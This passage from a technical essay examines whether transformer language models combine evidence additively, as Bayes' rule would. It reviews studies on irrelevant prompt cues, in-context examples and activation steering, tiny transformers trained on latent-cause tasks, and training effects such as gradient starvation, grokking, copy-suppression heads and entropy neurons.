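Relation heads may do something similar for particular types of question. Chughtai and colleagues found that the relation heads for capital cities promote some cities more than others, by similar amounts whatever the country. This would be a sensible prior if those cities are the right answer more often, but the researchers didn't check this. For a prompt about which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the MLP layers promoted Niger and Burkina Faso most, which fits this interpretation less well.

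## Do separate cues in a prompt add up?

Separate cues often add up, to a good approximation. When researchers vary several details of a prompt at once, the log-odds between two answers are usually close to a sum of one effect per detail. Whether cues in the input add up is a different question from whether heads and neurons add separate terms, because one sub-circuit may respond to many cues, and many sub-circuits may respond to the same cue.

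### Ten animals and a favourite number

Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, measured how language models respond to details that are irrelevant to the question. The four kinds of detail were a list of ten animals, the wording of a story about a walk, typing errors in the story, and a block of made-up technical metadata. The prompt then asked one of three questions, which were whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm if it prevents five greater harms, and whether the model is conscious. Pairing each kind of detail with each question gave 12 settings.

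The researchers tested 16 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In each setting, they gave each model 12,000 random prompts and recorded the log-odds between the two answers. They then fitted the formula

$$\hat\ell(s) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the option in position *i* of the prompt, such as *dolphin* in third place, and $\beta_i(s_i)$ is its effect. On prompts that they had kept out of the fitting, the formula explained a median of about 75% of the variance in the log-odds. The figure ranged from about 30% to 99%, depending on the model and the setting. It tended to be lowest for typing errors and highest for metadata.

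Part of the unexplained quarter comes from estimation error rather than interactions. The formula has 2,000 effects to estimate, one for each of the 200 animals in each of the ten positions, and each animal appears in a given position in only about 60 of the 12,000 prompts.

The combined effect of such details can be large. In one example, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" to the moral question with 6% probability after a six-sentence story, and with 99.93% probability after a reworded version with the same meaning. The log-odds rose by 10 nats, an average of 1.7 nats per sentence, so each reworded sentence multiplied the odds by about five on average.

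The formula often remained accurate for prompts in which most of the cues favoured the same answer, where the log-odds moved much further than in random prompts. This makes it unlikely that weak cues add only because any smooth function is nearly linear over small changes.

### Every combination of ten choices

Boix-Adsera and Tessler also ran an experiment that needs no fitted formula. They assigned two animals to each of ten positions, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and measured the log-odds of 5 over 7 for all of them. If $x_i$ is +1 for one animal in position *i* and −1 for the other, we can write the log-odds exactly as

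$$f(x) = c_0 + \sum_i c_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij} x_i x_j + \dots,$$

where the remaining terms involve three or more positions. The variance of *f* over all the lists is the sum of the squares of every coefficient except $c_0$. We can therefore divide the variance exactly between single animals, pairs and larger groups. With only two positions, $c_{12}$ is a quarter of the interaction between them.

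For Qwen2.5-7B, single animals accounted for an average of 87.3% of the variance over 16 sets of animals, and including pairs raised the total to 96.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, single animals and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. The pattern was similar for lists of 12 and 14 animals, and for ten sentences that each had two wordings.

These percentages make the additive approximation look slightly better than it is. If single effects explain 87.3% of the variance, the typical error of an additive prediction is 36% as large as the typical variation between lists. Including the pairwise effects reduces this error to 18%.

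A high share for single effects can also hide a strong interaction. In the earlier example of two redundant components, single effects account for 71% of the variance if all four cases are equally common, even though the interaction is −3.0. The animals are much closer to additive than that. There are 45 pairs of positions, and together they account for only 9.5% of the variance, or about 0.2% each. A single position accounts for nearly 9% on average. (A few of the pairs could still interact strongly.)

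The text around the list also seems to have a separate effect. Boix-Adsera and Tessler reworded it in fifteen ways and plotted the log-odds against the total of the animals' estimated effects. The lines for the different wordings were nearly parallel but at different heights, as we would expect if each wording added a constant. However, a single slope per wording could miss changes in the effects of individual animals.

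The additive formula generally fitted worse when a list could contain the same animal more than once. A second mention may have less effect than the first, but the poorer fit could also come from applying the formula to lists unlike those used to estimate the effects. The researchers estimated the effects from lists without repeats, then tested the formula on lists with unusually high or low predicted scores.

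### Cues that are not evidence

None of these details is evidence about the right answer. Whether a squirrel "darted" or "zipped" across a path has no bearing on whether causing one harm to prevent five is right. Each wording has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its correct weight of evidence is zero. If a network gives six such cues 1.7 nats each and adds them accurately, its conclusion is still baseless, so additivity in the log-odds doesn't show that a model reasons soundly.

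The same cues might instead be evidence about the next word. A language model learns to predict text, and perhaps passages that mention wasps and vipers continue differently from passages about pandas. Boix-Adsera and Tessler speculate that each cue may be weakly correlated with one of the answers. In support of this, cues often pushed different models in the same direction, most clearly when the cues were animals, as might happen if the models had learned the same associations from similar text. But nobody has compared the effect sizes with the frequencies in the training data, or checked whether the cues are independent given the next word.

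The researchers don't offer a mechanism for the additivity, and the measurements are compatible with several. Ten sub-circuits might each respond to one animal and write separate terms to the logits, or a single sub-circuit might add up all ten cues early in the network and write one term at the end. The log-odds would be additive in both cases, so we can't infer the number of parallel circuits from these results.

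### Examples that count for less and less

Worked examples in a prompt are a better test of Bayesian reasoning because they do carry information about the task. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied prompts with up to 128 examples. Each example asks whether the model would make a certain statement, then gives the answer of a particular persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompt ends with a new question, and the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer it as the persona would.

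Suppose each example multiplies the odds on the persona by the same factor, and the examples are independent given whether the persona applies. Bayes' rule then says the log-odds should rise in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. Earlier studies had found that models gain less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the contribution of the *n*th example shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. The total of *N* such contributions is roughly proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, so the log-odds are

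$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where *b* is the prior log-odds and γ sets the strength of the examples.

If α is 0, every example counts fully. If α is 0.5, a hundred examples supply only ten times as much evidence as one. The log-odds still grow without limit as examples are added, whereas the evidence from equally correlated Gaussian signals levels off. So the formula discounts additional examples, but not in the way that kind of correlation requires.

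The discount also depends only on the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues drew the examples at random from sets of 1,000 questions and did not test repeated examples, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would recognise and ignore a duplicate or count it as new evidence.

We also can't tell whether the discount is a mistake. It makes the model more cautious than a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent, but they may not be independent. People who agree with one narcissistic statement are more likely to agree with another, even if they aren't narcissists in general. If the examples overlap in this way, later ones should count for less.

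### Steering as a change in the prior

Bigelow and colleagues combined the examples with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. They computed the vector, *d*, by subtracting the model's average internal state after answers that don't match the persona from its average state after answers that do. They then added *m* times *d* at one layer.

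Suppose the model's log-odds on the persona are a linear function of its residual stream *v* at that layer, so that they equal $w \cdot v + k$ for some vector *w* and constant *k*. After steering, they are

$$w \cdot (v + m d) + k = (w \cdot v + k) + m\,(w \cdot d).$$

The last term doesn't depend on *v*, so it is the same whatever the prompt contains. Writing *a* for $w \cdot d$, the full formula is

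$$\log\text{-odds} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The steering term only shifts the constant *b*, so the researchers describe steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence. This distinction is partly a choice of description, because extra evidence that was the same for every prompt would also add a constant, and would have the same effect in the formula as a different prior.

The formula predicts how steering changes the crossover point, which is the number of examples at which the log-odds reach zero. With the made-up values *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover point is 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 nats to the log-odds lowers it to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 nats raises it to 36. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and measured crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

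For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. When they predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. This strongly supports the general shape of the curve but is weaker evidence for exact additivity. Many of the probabilities are close to 1, where large errors in the log-odds barely change the probability. Each value is also an average over 100 prompts, so interactions in individual prompts could have cancelled out. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula describes averages better than single prompts.

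The architecture doesn't guarantee the linear assumption either, since many non-linear layers come after the one where the researchers added the vector. The assumption held only within a limited range of steering strengths. Beyond that range, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even after many examples. In phi-4-mini, another language model, steering had no clear effect.

Evidence builds up less regularly in ordinary text than in lists of similar examples. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. The researchers note that the amount of evidence varies enormously from one text to another, which makes it hard to predict with a simple formula like the one for lists.

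### Two observations and one average

How a transformer combines evidence internally is easier to study on a task where the correct weights for the evidence are known. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on sequences with a simple hidden structure. A cause is plus or minus with equal probability. Each of its two effects has the same sign as the cause with probability *p* and the opposite sign otherwise, independently of the other effect. The network receives symbols for the cause and the two effects in random order and predicts the next one.

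One positive effect provides a weight of evidence of $\lambda = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$ for a positive cause. The prior is even and the effects are independent given the cause, so simple addition is exactly right. With *p* = 0.8:

| Effects seen | Correct log-odds of a positive cause | Correct probability | Log-odds if the network averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Two positive | 2.77 | 94% | 1.39 |
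| One positive, one negative | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Each network has two attention layers, but only one is useful. Mohammadpour and Franke found that the residual stream just after this layer was almost exactly the sum of one vector for the first symbol and one for the second, with nearly equal weights. The part that depended on the combination of symbols was negligible in all 45 networks.

The stream contained an average of the two observations, not their sum. On average, each symbol's vector was 0.54 to 0.57 times as long as when the symbol appeared alone. Two positive effects therefore moved the stream about as far in the "positive" direction as one did, and two conflicting effects cancelled. The stream encoded the direction of the evidence but not the number of observations supporting it.

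Attention tends to average because of the softmax. A head gives each token it reads a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If it reads *n* observations equally, its output is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for observation *i*. Ten identical observations produce the same output as one. Bayes' rule needs the sum, which is *n* times as large.

The residual stream complicates this slightly because it also keeps a copy of the current token's own vector. Suppose the head attends only to the current token when it is the first observation, and only to the earlier one when there are two. After one observation, the stream contains $2v_1$, one copy from the token itself and one from the head. After two observations, it contains $v_1 + v_2$. Each observation has half the weight it would have alone, so the result is again an average.

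The observations in this task are independent, so a network that only averaged them within a head would be underconfident, giving a probability of 80% where 94% is correct. Averaging would prevent double counting if the observations were copies of one another.

### How a network can restore the count

A network can recover the missing factor of *n* in several ways. Separate heads could each read one observation, since the weights add up to 1 only within a head and the residual stream adds the outputs of different heads in full. A later layer could also multiply the average by the number of observations, if that number is available in the stream.

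A single attention head can nearly add up observations if it gives most of its attention to a neutral token. Suppose the neutral token has 98 times the attention weight of each observation and contributes a vector of zero. One observation then gets 1/99 of the attention, and two get 2/100 between them, or 1.98 times as much. The output is small, but fixed weights can enlarge it. The approximation fails when there are enough observations to take much of the attention from the neutral token.

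In the networks that Mohammadpour and Franke trained, most of the correction came instead from the final normalisation, which divides the stream by its size. The stream contains the evidence about the cause and vectors that indicate which of the three variables have appeared. Measured from their average, these three vectors add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. This part of the stream is therefore about half as long after two observations as after one.

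Suppose the evidence has a length of 1 after either one or two observations, while the part that identifies the variables has a length of 4 after one observation and 2 after two. If the two parts are at right angles, the total length falls from √17 (about 4.1) to √5 (about 2.2). Dividing by this length makes the evidence 1.8 times as large after two observations as after one, close to the factor of two that Bayes' rule requires.

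Normalisation usually makes it harder to test for separate terms, but here it does part of the calculation. If a researcher fixed the normalisation scale at its value for one observation, a second, agreeing observation would add little or nothing, whereas the complete network does count it.

Mohammadpour and Franke also tested whether this method carried over beyond the training data. For one set of symbols per network, they never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects. On these sequences, the log-odds after two agreeing effects were higher than after one, but not twice as high. The stream had shrunk only 67% as much as it did for the other symbols. The network had learned a method that was only partly general.

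The researchers then added a vector in the direction that represents belief about the cause. This changed the predictions for both the cause and the remaining effect, in nearly the proportions that Bayes' rule requires. For example, when *p* = 0.8, an 80% probability that the cause is positive should go with a 68% probability that the remaining effect is positive. The same vector changed the log-odds of the cause more after two observations than after one, because normalisation also enlarged the vector. So steering doesn't shift the log-odds by a constant amount in these networks, although it did in the formula for personas.

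We shouldn't expect large models to count evidence in this particular way. It relies on having exactly three variables, and the networks never had to combine more than two effects. Mohammadpour and Franke say their results don't transfer directly to large models.

### Small transformers that match Bayes' rule closely

Larger networks can match Bayes' rule more closely on harder tasks. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on problems where they could calculate the correct probabilities. In one task, each of 20 inputs has a different output, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After seven pairs, the next output is equally likely to be any of the remaining 13. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair the inputs with the outputs, so the network can't have memorised them.

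The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy and found an average difference of 0.003 bits between the network's predictions and the correct values. This task resembles using remainders to narrow down a number, because each observation rules out some answers completely and leaves the others equally likely.

Their second task can't be solved by simply adding evidence. A hidden state takes one of five values and changes at random from step to step, producing a visible symbol each time. The network is told the probabilities for the changes and the symbols. If $q_{t-1}(r)$ is the probability of state *r* after the previous symbol, the correct update is

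$$q_t(s) \propto P(o_t \mid s) \sum_r P(s \mid r)\, q_{t-1}(r),$$

where $o_t$ is the new symbol. Multiplying by the first factor adds the new evidence to the logarithm of the probability. But the sum over previous states is a mixture, so it has to come before the logarithm.

Suppose there are two states, we are 99% sure of the current one, and the state has a 90% chance of staying the same at each step. After one step, before we see another symbol, our confidence should drop to 89%, and the log-odds from 4.6 to 2.1. Old evidence counts for less because the state may have changed since. This is another reason why a model that discounts some of the evidence in its prompt isn't necessarily making a mistake.

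The network's average error in entropy was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. The error was 0.029 bits on sequences of 50 symbols, which suggests that the network had learned a fairly general way of updating. However, Agarwal and colleagues used another transformer of about the same size when they compared architectures, and its error was 0.049 bits, roughly 650 times the first network's error on 20 symbols. Near-exact inference therefore depends on how researchers configure and train the network, as well as on the architecture.

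Two forecasts can have the same entropy and still disagree, as 90% and 10% do, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. For the hidden-state task, they report a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) of 0.018. Either figure would indicate a close match, but they can't both be right for the same predictions, because a KL divergence that small would limit the total variation distance to less than 0.008.

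A network can produce accurate probabilities without adding one term per observation. In the task with 20 pairs, removing any single layer made the error more than ten times as large, so the layers seem to build on one another's results. The researchers also tested how well a linear formula could recover the correct uncertainty from the residual stream before and after each component. The formula's accuracy improved most after the MLP layers, which suggests that they do most of the numerical updating, while attention mainly retrieves the information they need.

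## Does training produce parallel circuits, and does it correct for overlap?

Training can produce several circuits whose evidence adds up. Because training adjusts all their terms together, it also tends to shrink the terms of circuits that overlap. Neither outcome is guaranteed, because a network can also lower its loss by enlarging the output of the circuits it already has, and weights that suit the training data can be badly wrong on other data.

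### How much another circuit lowers the loss

Vaintrob argues in a post about forecasters that adding parallel circuits lowers the loss very quickly. Suppose each circuit gives the right answer odds of 100 to 1, and the circuits are independent given the answer. Two circuits then give odds of 10,000 to 1, and three give 1,000,000 to 1. If the right answer has odds of *O* to 1, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + 1/*O*), which is close to 1/*O* when *O* is large, so each added circuit divides the loss by about 100.

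Each new circuit divides the loss by about 100 if every circuit favours the right answer every time, as the frequencies do in modular addition. But Vaintrob describes circuits that are about 99% accurate, and a calibrated circuit that always gives odds of 100 to 1 is wrong once in 101 cases. Two such circuits disagree in about 2% of cases, where the combined odds are even and the loss is 0.69. These disagreements account for most of the average loss with two circuits, which is 0.015. The average loss is 0.056 with one circuit and 0.0016 with three, so the second circuit divides it by about four and the third by about nine.

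Overlap reduces the gain further. Suppose the second circuit copies the first in some share of cases and is independent of it in the rest.

| Share of cases copied | Correct odds when the circuits agree | Loss if each keeps its full weight | Loss with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 to 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 910 to 1 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 197 to 1 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| 100% | 100 to 1 | 0.091 | 0.056 |

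Copying in 10% of cases divides the correct odds by eleven. At 50%, adding a second circuit at full weight is hardly better than leaving it out, and at 100% it is much worse. The best weights avoid this by reducing each circuit's term from 4.6 nats to 2.6 if half the cases are copied, and to 2.3 if all are.

### One error for every term

Gradient descent, the usual training method, can find these smaller weights. It changes each weight according to how the loss responds to it. The loss on one example is $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where *y* is the right answer. Differentiating with respect to the logit of any answer *a* gives

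$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a} = p_a - \mathbf{1}[a = y],$$

where the last symbol is 1 if *a* is the right answer and 0 otherwise. This is the predicted probability minus the true one. Since $z_a$ is a sum of terms $t_{i,a}$, the derivative with respect to each term is the same (if we hold the normalisation scale fixed):

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t_{i,a}} = p_a - \mathbf{1}[a = y] \quad \text{for every sub-circuit } i.$$

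In the made-up Colosseum example, the network gave *Italy* 84%, *Rome* 11% and *Spain* 4%, so the errors are −0.16, +0.11 and +0.04. Every sub-circuit receives these same three numbers, but how much it changes depends on its own weights and on how active it was. If the rest of the network already gives *Italy* 99%, every sub-circuit receives an error of only −0.01 for *Italy*. Training therefore fits each term to what the other terms leave unexplained.

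If two sub-circuits each write the full 1.39 nats for the same signal, as in the earlier example of double counting, the network gives a probability of 94% when 80% is correct. Because the average error is 0.14, training lowers both terms equally until each is 0.69 and the total is right. If one sub-circuit already writes 1.39 and the other writes nothing, the average error is zero and neither changes. Training therefore corrects the total, but the split between the two sub-circuits depends on their starting values.

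### Fitting weights separately or together

Logistic regression fits its weights jointly in this way, unlike naive Bayes. It adjusts them until, for every term *i*,

$$\sum_n \big(p^{(n)} - y^{(n)}\big)\, t_i^{(n)} = 0,$$

where *n* runs over the training examples, $p^{(n)}$ is the predicted probability of answer *a*, and $y^{(n)}$ is 1 if *a* is right and 0 if not. At that point, no change in the weight of any term would reduce the remaining error.

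*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression with naive Bayes as the training set grows. Logistic regression ends up with the lower error rate, but naive Bayes may approach its own, higher final error rate much faster, which fits its advantage on small data sets.

Boosting also builds a sum in which each term allows for the others. AdaBoost, the best-known version, trains simple classifiers one after another, giving more weight to the examples the earlier ones got wrong, and adds up the classifiers' weighted votes. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani showed in *Additive Logistic Regression* (2000) that this amounts to fitting the log-odds as a sum of functions, one function at a time.

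In Real AdaBoost, each classifier contributes half the log-odds it estimates on the reweighted examples. If the sum so far implies odds of 10 to 1, a misclassified example counts ten times as much in the next round as a correctly classified one. After the reweighting, an exact copy of the latest classifier would estimate even odds everywhere and contribute zero.

A neural network keeps adjusting all its terms during training, while AdaBoost never changes a term after adding it. In this respect a network is closer to backfitting, an older method that Friedman and colleagues also describe. Backfitting repeatedly refits each term to the residual left by the others. AdaBoost's classifiers are often "stumps", decision trees with a single split, which each depend on only one input. The first two claims about a sum of logits therefore hold for a sum of stumps, but the third generally doesn't, because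 the size of each term depends on which classifiers were added before it.

### What joint fitting guarantees

If the terms stay fixed and training adjusts only a constant and one weight per term, the loss has a single minimum, and training can find the best weights for those terms on the training distribution. For the Gaussian signals with a correlation of 0.8, those weights are 3.33 and −1.67.

The guarantee covers only the weights for a given set of terms. A neural network also learns the terms, and training may produce a poor set. If the true log-odds include an interaction that no term represents, some probabilities will be wrong even with the best weights.

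The weights also depend on the correlations in the training data. Suppose the two Gaussian signals keep their means and variances but become independent. The correct log-odds is now $2x_1 + x_2$, the naive sum that was the worst rule before, but the network still computes $3.33x_1 - 1.67x_2$. Its error rate rises from 13% to 25%, which is worse than ignoring the second signal (16%), and its log-odds are 2.8 times too large.

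### Larger logits instead of more circuits

Vaintrob also suggests why a network might stop adding circuits. After learning a few, and perhaps memorising the leftover examples, it may classify all its training data correctly. It can then always lower the loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor.

Suppose one circuit gives the right answer a margin of 4.6 nats on every training example. Doubling its output lowers the training loss to 0.0001, the same as adding a second circuit of equal strength. But doubling the output has the same effect as adding an exact copy of the circuit, so if the circuit is wrong in one new case out of 101, the loss on new cases rises from 0.056 to 0.091. An independent second circuit would have lowered it to 0.015. The larger logits also shrink the shared error on the training data from 0.01 to 0.0001, which leaves a new circuit very little to learn from.

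There is good evidence that logits grow in this way. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113. Once a network classified all its training examples correctly, its updates lined up closely with the direction that only enlarges the logits.

Learning eventually stops completely because the computer rounds its numbers. In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves it unchanged. When the right answer leads every other by more than about 16 nats, the computer therefore rounds that answer's probability to exactly 1, and its error becomes zero. Networks that had begun to generalise without weight decay stopped improving when this rounding set in. When Prieto and colleagues used 64-bit numbers, the rounding set in later and accuracy on new questions rose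 further.

They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. With the usual softmax, raising a score from 10 to 20 while a rival stays at 0 raises the odds from about 22,000 to 485 million; with the replacement, they rise from 11 to 21. Adding scores no longer multiplies the odds, so the Bayesian reading of the sum no longer applies to the raw scores. Networks that had stayed at chance on new questions now learned to answer them. The replacement prevents the rounding but also makes the error shrink more slowly, so we can't tell from this result alone which of the two mattered. The researchers measured accuracy on new questions, which doesn't show how many parallel circuits the networks learned.

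### What weight decay changes

Weight decay limits the size of logits by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Suppose there are two answers, and the margin on every training example equals a single weight *s*. The gradient of the loss pushes *s* up with strength $1/(1+e^s)$. If weight decay adds $0.0005s^2$ to the loss, it pushes *s* down with strength $0.001s$. The two balance when *s* is about 5.2 and the right answer has a probability of 99.5%. The remaining 0.5% error persists, so it can still train another circuit.

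Weight decay can also favor spreading a margin over several terms. If the penalty is the square of each weight, a margin of 5 has a penalty of 25 when it comes from one weight, but 12.5 when two weights supply 2.5 each. The reduction is the same if the second term is a copy of the first, so it gives no reason for the evidence to be independent. The effect also depends on depth. If each contribution is the product of two weights in successive layers, splitting the margin doesn't reduce the penalty, and if it is the product of three, splitting increases the penalty.

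In modular addition, a better reason to use different circuits is that adding a second wave can raise the right answer's lead far more than doubling the first.

Most of the experiments concern grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and that weaker decay delayed grokking. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), stronger decay removed the delay on similar tasks. But too much decay can prevent grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with 12,000 parameters on addition with a modulus of 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0.

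*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tracked the overall size of a network's weights. The size rose while the network memorised its examples. Weight decay then reduced it, and the network generalised when the size fell to a particular value. That value varied by only a few percent for a given network, task and strength of decay.

But a network can generalise without its weights shrinking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic with no weight decay while the weights kept growing. Prieto and colleagues report the same with their modified softmax. Weight decay is therefore probably one of several ways to keep the error from vanishing too early. None of these results shows that the extra training builds additional independent circuits.

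### A strong feature can starve the others

The shared error that prevents double counting can also prevent a network from learning useful features. If one feature is enough to give the right answer a probability of 99%, the error left to train the other features drops from 0.5 at even odds to 0.01. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this "gradient starvation" and described the case where common features slow the learning of rare ones.

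In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified, linearised network with two possible answers and two features, when the features differ in strength and their learning is linked.

They also showed this in a small example with two groups of points on a plane. When the groups interlocked, the network used both coordinates to separate them. After a slight shift that let a straight line separate the groups, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor weight decay changed this, so weight decay doesn't always lead a network to use more of the evidence. Penalizing the squared logits made the network use both coordinates again.

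In a larger test, the network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The researchers mislabelled a quarter of the images and coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. A normally trained network got 23.7% of the test images right, while one trained with the logit penalty got 68.4%.

Even a network that weighed the training evidence correctly would do badly on this test, so starvation isn't the whole explanation. If the two training sets are the same size, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. The signals are independent given the label, so Bayes' rule gives colour a weight of 1.73 nats and shape 1.10. A network with these weights would follow colour whenever the two disagree and get only 10% of the test images right. The penalty helped because it gave shape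 more influence relative to colour than the training data justified. Pezeshki and colleagues found that the penalised network had still learned colour but was much less confident about it. They acknowledge choosing every method's settings with access to the test conditions.

### Networks that learn only some of the views

A photograph of a car may show its wheels, headlights and windows, any one of which could be enough to identify it. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) call these multiple views and argue that a single network tends to learn only some of them.

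In Allen-Zhu and Li's simplest example, each class has two features. 80% of the examples contain both, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. A network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the examples. Once its errors on those are negligible, the remaining 10% are too few for it to learn the other feature, so it memorises them. Accuracy reaches 100% on the training data but stays at 90% on new data. Which feature a network learns depends on its random starting weights, so several separately trained networks will usually cover both features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer network on artificial data.

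Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, fit the theory.

| How they trained ResNet-28-2, an image classifier | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| One network | 76.4% |
| Ten separate networks, outputs averaged | 81.1% |
| Ten networks trained together as a sum | 73.2% |
| One network trained to match the ten separate ones | 79.0% |

The ten networks trained as a sum have the same structure as the ten trained separately, but they share one error. Once some of them classify an image correctly, that error is small, so the others get little training signal from the image. With larger classifiers, memory limited the sum to four to six networks. Networks trained jointly did slightly better than a single network but clearly worse than networks trained separately. A network with room for many parallel circuits therefore doesn't necessarily learn to use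 different evidence in each.

The last row shows that one network can learn more of the views if it is trained to match the ten networks' combined probabilities, such as "90% cat, 10% car", instead of a single right label. Its error then reaches zero only when it reproduces those probabilities, which requires features it wouldn't need to predict the label alone.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured accuracy but didn't test whether the views are independent given the class or whether the network weights them correctly. Their theory also raises the question of why networks trained on modular addition learn several frequencies when any one of them determines the answer. Probably a single frequency gives the right answer such a narrow lead that the error stays large enough for the network to learn more frequencies.

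### A head that suppresses copying

Training can correct for a fixed amount of overlap by shrinking the circuits' contributions to the logits. If the overlap varies from prompt to prompt, the network would need a component that responds to the other components. Some attention heads in language models behave roughly like this.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second *love*, and suppressing it makes *war* more likely.

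The head's weights fit this description closely. For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to the token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. Keeping only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence.

The same mechanism explains why some heads seem to work against the right answer in the indirect object task. They partly cancel what the name movers write, so removing the name movers leaves less to cancel. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in that task to two suppressing heads.

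The head also makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. (The paper's statement that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident contradicts its own measurements.) We would expect a correction for double counting to reduce overconfidence. If three heads each add 1 nat to *love* because of the same earlier occurrence, and the evidence justifies only 1.5 nats in total, a fourth head could subtract the other 1.5. That head's term wouldn't depend on a signal of its own, so the second claim about a sum of logits would be false even though the total was right.

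However, as far as these results show, the head responds to how strongly earlier components predict a word, not to whether their evidence overlaps. It would also suppress a prediction based on three independent pieces of evidence. McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why such heads form, which they call speculative. The heads might reduce overconfidence in general, cancel crude copying by earlier layers, or offset a side effect of using the same matrix for the embedding and unembedding. The last explanation wouldn't account for the weaker suppressing heads in models with separate matrices.

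### Neurons that lower confidence

Other components reduce the model's confidence in all its answers at once. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons write large vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so they add very little directly to any logit. But they increase the residual stream's norm, so the final normalisation divides the whole stream by a larger number.

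If such a neuron adds a vector as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, the scale grows by a factor of 1.41. A margin of 2.6 nats then falls to 1.8, but the order of the answers barely changes. Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it holds the scale fixed.

Dividing all the logits by one number can correct for equally correlated signals, but it also shrinks the prior. Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. A model could in principle use these neurons to adjust the prior separately. One of them, in the model Pythia 410M, brings the output closer to those frequencies by suppressing common words, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them too often.

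In the clearest example, the researchers showed 100-token passages twice in a row to GPT-2 Small. On the second pass, induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, so the model becomes very confident. One entropy neuron also becomes more active. When the researchers held that neuron at its first-pass average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. When they made the three strongest induction heads attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activity dropped almost to its first-pass level.

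Three heads that rely on the same earlier passage provide overlapping evidence, so a neuron that responds to them by lowering confidence could be correcting for the overlap. Stolfo and colleagues describe this behaviour more simply as hedging. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. This would help any overconfident model, whether the overconfidence came from overlap, memorisation or overly large logits.

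Patrawala and colleagues found cancellation between neighbouring layers in 2026, but it's unclear whether this corrects for overlap, because two outputs can have negative similarity whether or not they carry the same evidence. Neither McDougall and colleagues nor Stolfo and colleagues show that the components they studied correct for correlated evidence, so that remains an interpretation.

To test whether a network corrects for overlap, one could compare prompts where several copying heads rely on the same earlier occurrence of a word with prompts where they rely on separate occurrences, keeping their total support for the word equal. A suppressing head or entropy neuron that corrects for overlap should respond more strongly when the heads share a source, while one that only limits confidence should respond equally in both cases.
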